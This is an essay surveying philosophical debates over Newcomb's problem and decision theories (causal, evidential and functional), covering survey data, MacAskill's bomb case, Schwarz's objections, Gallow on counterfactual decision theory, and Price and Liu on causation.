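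Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on a 2020 survey of around 2,000 philosophers. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the Newcomb question favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% gave some other answer. (Respondents could choose more than one option.) Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. The split was less even among 48 decision theorists, of whom 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, or about 35 people against 10, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post about the data. Polls of people outside philosophy have more often favoured one box.

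### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" When the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxers win $990,000 on average and two-boxers win $11,000. One-boxers argue that a theory of rational choice should help people get what they want, and that people who follow CDT can expect to get less.

Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Gibbard and Harper drew this conclusion in 1978, and James Joyce defended a similar answer in 1999. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, quote Lewis's explanation that the riches "were reserved for the irrational".

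Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play, and the predictor is right about exactly 99% of each group.

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get nothing |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 990 people get $1,000 each |

The one-boxers do far better overall, but in each column the two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. A causal decision theorist compares people within a column, because nobody can choose her column once the predictor has left. On his view, the one-boxers are richer because most of them had a million dollars waiting, and they still gave up $1,000. A one-boxer compares the rows, because her choice puts her in one row or the other. The first comparison assumes premise 4 and the second assumes it is false, so neither side can use the table to persuade the other.

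Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems reward bad reasoning. They imagine a predictor who gives money to exactly the people who follow a rule of always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet. Two people could choose the same act for different reasons, and only the one following the rule would be paid. The payment would not make the rule a good way to make decisions in general. Yudkowsky and Soares say Newcomb's problem is different because its predictor responds only to the act she expects, not to how the agent arrived at it. Someone who takes one box on a whim is as likely to get the million as someone who takes it on principle, provided the predictor foresaw both equally well.

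This difference makes the charge of unfairness harder to sustain. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that calling one-boxers irrational assumes what is in dispute, and they are right. But their own answer, that an agent need only "predictably take one box" to get the high payout, also assumes what is in dispute. The causal decision theorist thinks that by the time she is choosing, she can no longer affect what the predictor expected.

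The same trouble arises with the claim by FDT's defenders that it does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, roughly one where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves or would behave. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks what "depends" means here. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often do better than FDT. If the dependence must be the kind CDT recognises, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. FDT comes out ahead only on a reading made to suit it, and Schwarz doubts that anyone has a neutral test.

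### What should we score?

People who agree that a decision theory should be judged by its results may still be evaluating different things. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) distinguishes the question of which acts are right from that of which decision procedure an agent should use. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she plays better if she follows rules about developing her pieces than if she thinks only about checkmate. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly show that it can be beneficial to be an agent who uses FDT. CDT and EDT are theories about acts, so on this reading they aren't really rivals of FDT.

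Following FDT is not always beneficial, either. Yudkowsky and Soares say parents should be glad to hear that their daughter follows it. MacAskill answers that this depends on the world she lives in, and that he would want her to follow anything else in a world that burned FDT's followers at the stake. He prefers to use CDT to evaluate acts, characters and everything else separately. On this view, it can be right to defect in a particular prisoner's dilemma and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates, if others can recognise such people and treat them better.

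Which decision theory does better can depend on what is being evaluated. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the philosopher Preston Greene proposes testing decision theories by how well they bring about what is ultimately valuable. Applied to dispositions, his test favours one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz points out that among agents already looking at the same boxes, CDT's followers leave with more money.

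Schwarz also thinks another way to build agents who do well is to change what they care about. Suppose two clones each get 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A clone who cares as much about the other's sentence as her own wants the lowest total. Her silence makes the total 2 years instead of 10 if the other stays silent, and the total is 10 either way if the other confesses, so she can follow CDT and stay silent. Similarly, a proud man who would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer will refuse to pay under CDT, and people who know this will leave him alone. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

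This is a good answer to the claim that evolution or a sensible engineer would favour FDT, but it doesn't help the purely selfish clone. Schwarz admits that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think that makes its recommendations right.

### A bomb in the left-hand box

In MacAskill's best-known objection, FDT tells an agent to choose a horrible death over a small fee. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor left a note saying that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never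 face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left because if the agent's decision function returned "Left" in this situation, the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this rule, an agent who is certain what each option will give her should take the one she values most.

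Defenders of taking Left say we should judge her policy by the chances she had before she saw the bomb. MacAskill attributes this standard to Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to FDT. Suppose she counts burning to death as a loss of a trillion trillion dollars. People who would take Left on seeing the bomb and the note lose $1 on average, because the predictor almost never puts a bomb in front of them. People who would take Right lose about $100. In the discussion below MacAskill's essay, a defender compares the agent who meets the bomb to a gambler who made a good bet, with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, and lost.

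MacAskill replies with the example of someone who expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but tasted both and preferred hummus. He says that, judged by her earlier expectations, she should order avocado, which is absurd. This objection fails because the defender is judging policies. Even before she tasted them, her best policy was to order whichever she turned out to like, and following it now means ordering hummus.

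The gambling comparison is weak because a gambler who has lost can't get her money back, while the agent facing the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100. The defender has shown that it was good to be someone who would take Left, but MacAskill could accept that and still deny that the agent should take Left now.

Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw two empty boxes, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb, so an updateless agent pays the $100 and the case is no objection to FDT. The case counts against FDT only if the simulation also saw a bomb, but then the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish agent might reason that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. The commenter concedes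 that updateless decision theory can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

Schwarz raises the same objection to FDT's verdict that blackmail victims should refuse to pay. Under FDT, a man should refuse even if paying $1 would save him from ruin and he knew he would never be blackmailed again. Schwarz finds this insane, since the man can no longer avoid being threatened. Schwarz adds that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

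Another of Schwarz's cases involves no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A follower of CDT in his place would have no children and be happier. One could reply that more followers of FDT get to exist, but Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better. It is hard to say who is right without deciding how to count people who were never born.

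### Which correlations does FDT keep?

Other criticisms question whether FDT gives definite advice. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and who fills the box according to the player's nationality. The predictor isn't running anything like the player's decision function, so FDT apparently recommends two-boxing. Most ways of predicting people are more like this than like a simulation. MacAskill thinks FDT loses much of its motivation here, because the original case for one-boxing had nothing to do with the predictor's method.

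Defenders can accept two-boxing in such cases, or they can say that the dependence is partial. The defender in the comments imagines that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that having read it partly explains this player's decision. If she had decided differently, those readers might have too, which would have changed the national pattern slightly, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction.

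Partial dependence would also help answer another objection. MacAskill imagines a series of mechanisms that fill the box, starting with a simple physical process like the smoking lesion and gradually becoming more like a mind. At some point FDT has to switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. The defender answers that every theory has switching points, since a tiny change in the odds can tip any close decision. But in a close decision the options are worth nearly the same, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. If a mechanism either counts as computing the agent's function or doesn't, a single step could take one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to hundreds of thousands of dollars better. FDT avoids such a jump only if dependence comes in degrees, and nobody has said how to measure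 them.

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator gives the negative of each answer. If it marks positive numbers there, the calculator does the same sums as ours. The device is physically the same on both interpretations. The defender of FDT replies that anyone who thinks minds are computations needs such facts too. That shows that others share the problem, but it doesn't solve it.

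A June 2026 post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, makes similar points and adds a new case. One predictor checks whether a player has a gene that almost always goes with two-boxing. Another runs a simulation of the player that is right 99.9% of the time and errs in exactly the cases where the gene does, so the two methods always give the same prediction. The first box contains $3,000 if the predictor expects one-boxing and is empty otherwise. The second box always contains $1,000. FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor used the gene, but only the first box if the predictor used the simulation. The post treats it as obvious that the method shouldn't matter when the predictions are always the same.

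That principle is more contentious than it looks. Suppose a machine waits until the player has chosen, then fills the first box if she took only that one. Suppose also that filling the box according to the gene would always happen to give the same result. A causal decision theorist takes one box if the machine determines the contents and both if the gene does, because only what the machine does would vary with his choice. Followers of FDT draw the same distinction between the gene and the simulation. The case therefore favours EDT more than CDT, although the post's author leans towards CDT.

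The author also believes that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. That is one person's estimate, but the theory clearly has few supporters among them. The argument continues on LessWrong, where a post titled "Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems" appeared in August 2025, and a July 2026 post proposes recasting the site's decision theories as "commitment theory".

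### Is there room between causation and correlation?

A reviewer of Drescher's *Good and Real* complained that the "subjunctive" relation Drescher uses to justify one-boxing behaves a lot like causation. The reviewer saw no reason to consider it more than a correlation unless it is equivalent to a causal relation.

Calling the link between two perfect twins' choices causal is a problem because each choice would then cause the other, even though moving one twin's hand does not move the other's. But calling it mere correlation would treat the twins' matching answers like the matching colours of the two pink calculators.

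So a relation can differ from both. Whether such a relation should guide choice is a harder question. If the reviewer assumes that only causal relations should, the complaint just repeats premise 4. But it is fair to ask Drescher for a rule for deciding which non-causal relations an agent should act on, and he admits he doesn't have a full theory of this relation.

### What "causal" means in causal decision theory

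The complaint assumes we know what causal decision theorists mean by "causal", but they have argued about that too. In 2023, Brian Hedden argued for counterfactual decision theory, which tells an agent to consider what would happen if she did each act. He thinks it is different from causal decision theory and better. Gallow replies in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that it is the most popular version of causal decision theory.

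In one of Hedden's cases, an agent wants a window broken and doesn't care how. Somebody else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If she throws her own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead, but throwing takes some effort. Her throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break whatever she does, so she has no reason to throw.

If CDT told agents to value whatever their acts would cause, it would give the wrong answer here. Gallow says CDT doesn't tell them this, and he distinguishes two meanings of "cause". The first is a particular event causing another, as her throw would cause the window to break. The second is *influence*, where how one thing turns out makes a difference to another. Whether she throws has no influence on whether the window breaks. Gallow thinks the first kind of causation matters for blame, since the thrower would owe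 somebody a new window, and the second matters for control. CDT is about control, so the usual slogan, that it judges an act by what the act can be expected to cause, is close enough in ordinary cases but not strictly correct.

The version of CDT that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper developed evaluates each act by what would result from it, without mentioning causes. It is causal because its supporters read "would" as holding fixed everything except the act and whatever the act influences. Gallow adds that Lewis and Joyce kept the name "causal" partly to avoid dividing causal decision theorists, who disagreed about how to analyse influence but agreed that influence was what mattered.

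Hedden also worried that CDT would ignore the value of an act in itself. Suppose an agent enjoys walks and also hopes that dinner, which is already prepared, includes cake. Her walk can't cause itself, so a causal theory might seem to leave out the pleasure of walking. Gallow shows that CDT includes this pleasure, because an outcome combines an act with a state of the world. If a walk and cake are each worth 2 to her, and there is a 50% chance of cake, walking has an expected value of 3 and staying in has an expected value of 1.

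If Gallow is right, a theory is acausal when it takes into account things outside the agent's causal influence. It isn't acausal merely because it uses "what would happen if" in place of "cause", or because it gives no credit for breaking a window that would have broken anyway. On Hedden's narrower use of "causal", Gibbard and Harper's theory would not be causal, so someone who took "acausal" to mean "not causal" would have to call it acausal, even though it recommends two-boxing.

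Schwarz rejects the idea that FDT, too, is a form of CDT with an unusual reading of "would". FDT favors refusing blackmail mainly because of situations where no blackmail occurs and the agent therefore refuses nothing. But on any reading of "would", if she were to refuse, she would refuse. FDT must therefore evaluate an act by what would happen if her decision function recommended it, not by what would happen if she did it.

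### Causation from the agent's point of view

Price and Liu suggest that the two camps might agree about Newcomb's problem if they thought differently about causation. They start with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to say "Click!" so that the envelope wouldn't contain a bill, even though someone had posted it the day before.

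Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. The man would be tuppence better off if he kept quiet, whatever is in the envelope, but people who pay the tuppence don't get bills. In 1954 Dummett called the link "quasi-causal", and by 1964 he was writing of backwards causation. If saying "Click!" causes the earlier absence of a bill, CDT recommends saying it too. Likewise, if turning down the $1,000 causes the predictor to have filled the opaque box, CDT recommends one-boxing.

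Whether this is a legitimate use of "cause" depends on an older question. Does it make sense to do A to get B because A causes B, or do we say that A causes B because it makes sense to do A to get B? Price and Liu think either answer creates a problem for the causal decision theorist. If he defines causation independently of what it makes sense to do, for instance by requiring causes to come before their effects, he has to explain why a rational person should respect that requirement when it leaves her poorer. If he defines causation by what it makes sense to do, he can't appeal to causes to settle whether one-boxing makes sense.

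Price and Liu prefer the second option, on which causal relations reflect how things depend on each other from a decision-maker's point of view. This doesn't turn every correlation into a cause. People who give up smoking to avoid the lesion's cancer get it just as often as smokers do, whereas one-boxers do get rich. We can establish the cancer rates by counting cases, without assuming anything about causes, so giving up smoking is a bad strategy on anybody's view.

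Price and Liu compare the dispute to one about chance. Suppose a reliable crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails. Lewis would say that the chance of heads is still 50% but shouldn't guide our bets in this case. The philosopher Ned Hall would say that the chance itself has become strange. Both would bet on tails, so they disagree only about how to use the word "chance". Price and Liu think the two-boxer is like someone who sees tails in the crystal ball and still accepts an even bet on heads because the coin is fair. Lewis's position is a little surprising, since he followed the crystal ball but took both boxes.

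A causal decision theorist can resist this appealing comparison. Someone who bets on heads after looking in the crystal ball can expect to lose, and would have won by betting on tails, whereas a two-boxer thinks he would have had $1,000 less if he had taken one box. Price and Liu rightly answer that this claim about what would have happened is as disputed as the claim about causes. But then their case for one-boxing rests on the fact that one-boxers get rich, which Lewis had already accepted without changing his mind.

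If Price and Liu's proposal succeeded, there would be much less need for the term "acausal". On the 1964 wording, one-boxers would reject premise 2 instead of premise 4, because the agent would causally influence the contents of the box. CDT would then recommend one-boxing. On the 1954 wording, the link would remain non-causal, and one-boxing would be a rational exception to CDT. Price and Liu regard the choice between these wordings as terminological.
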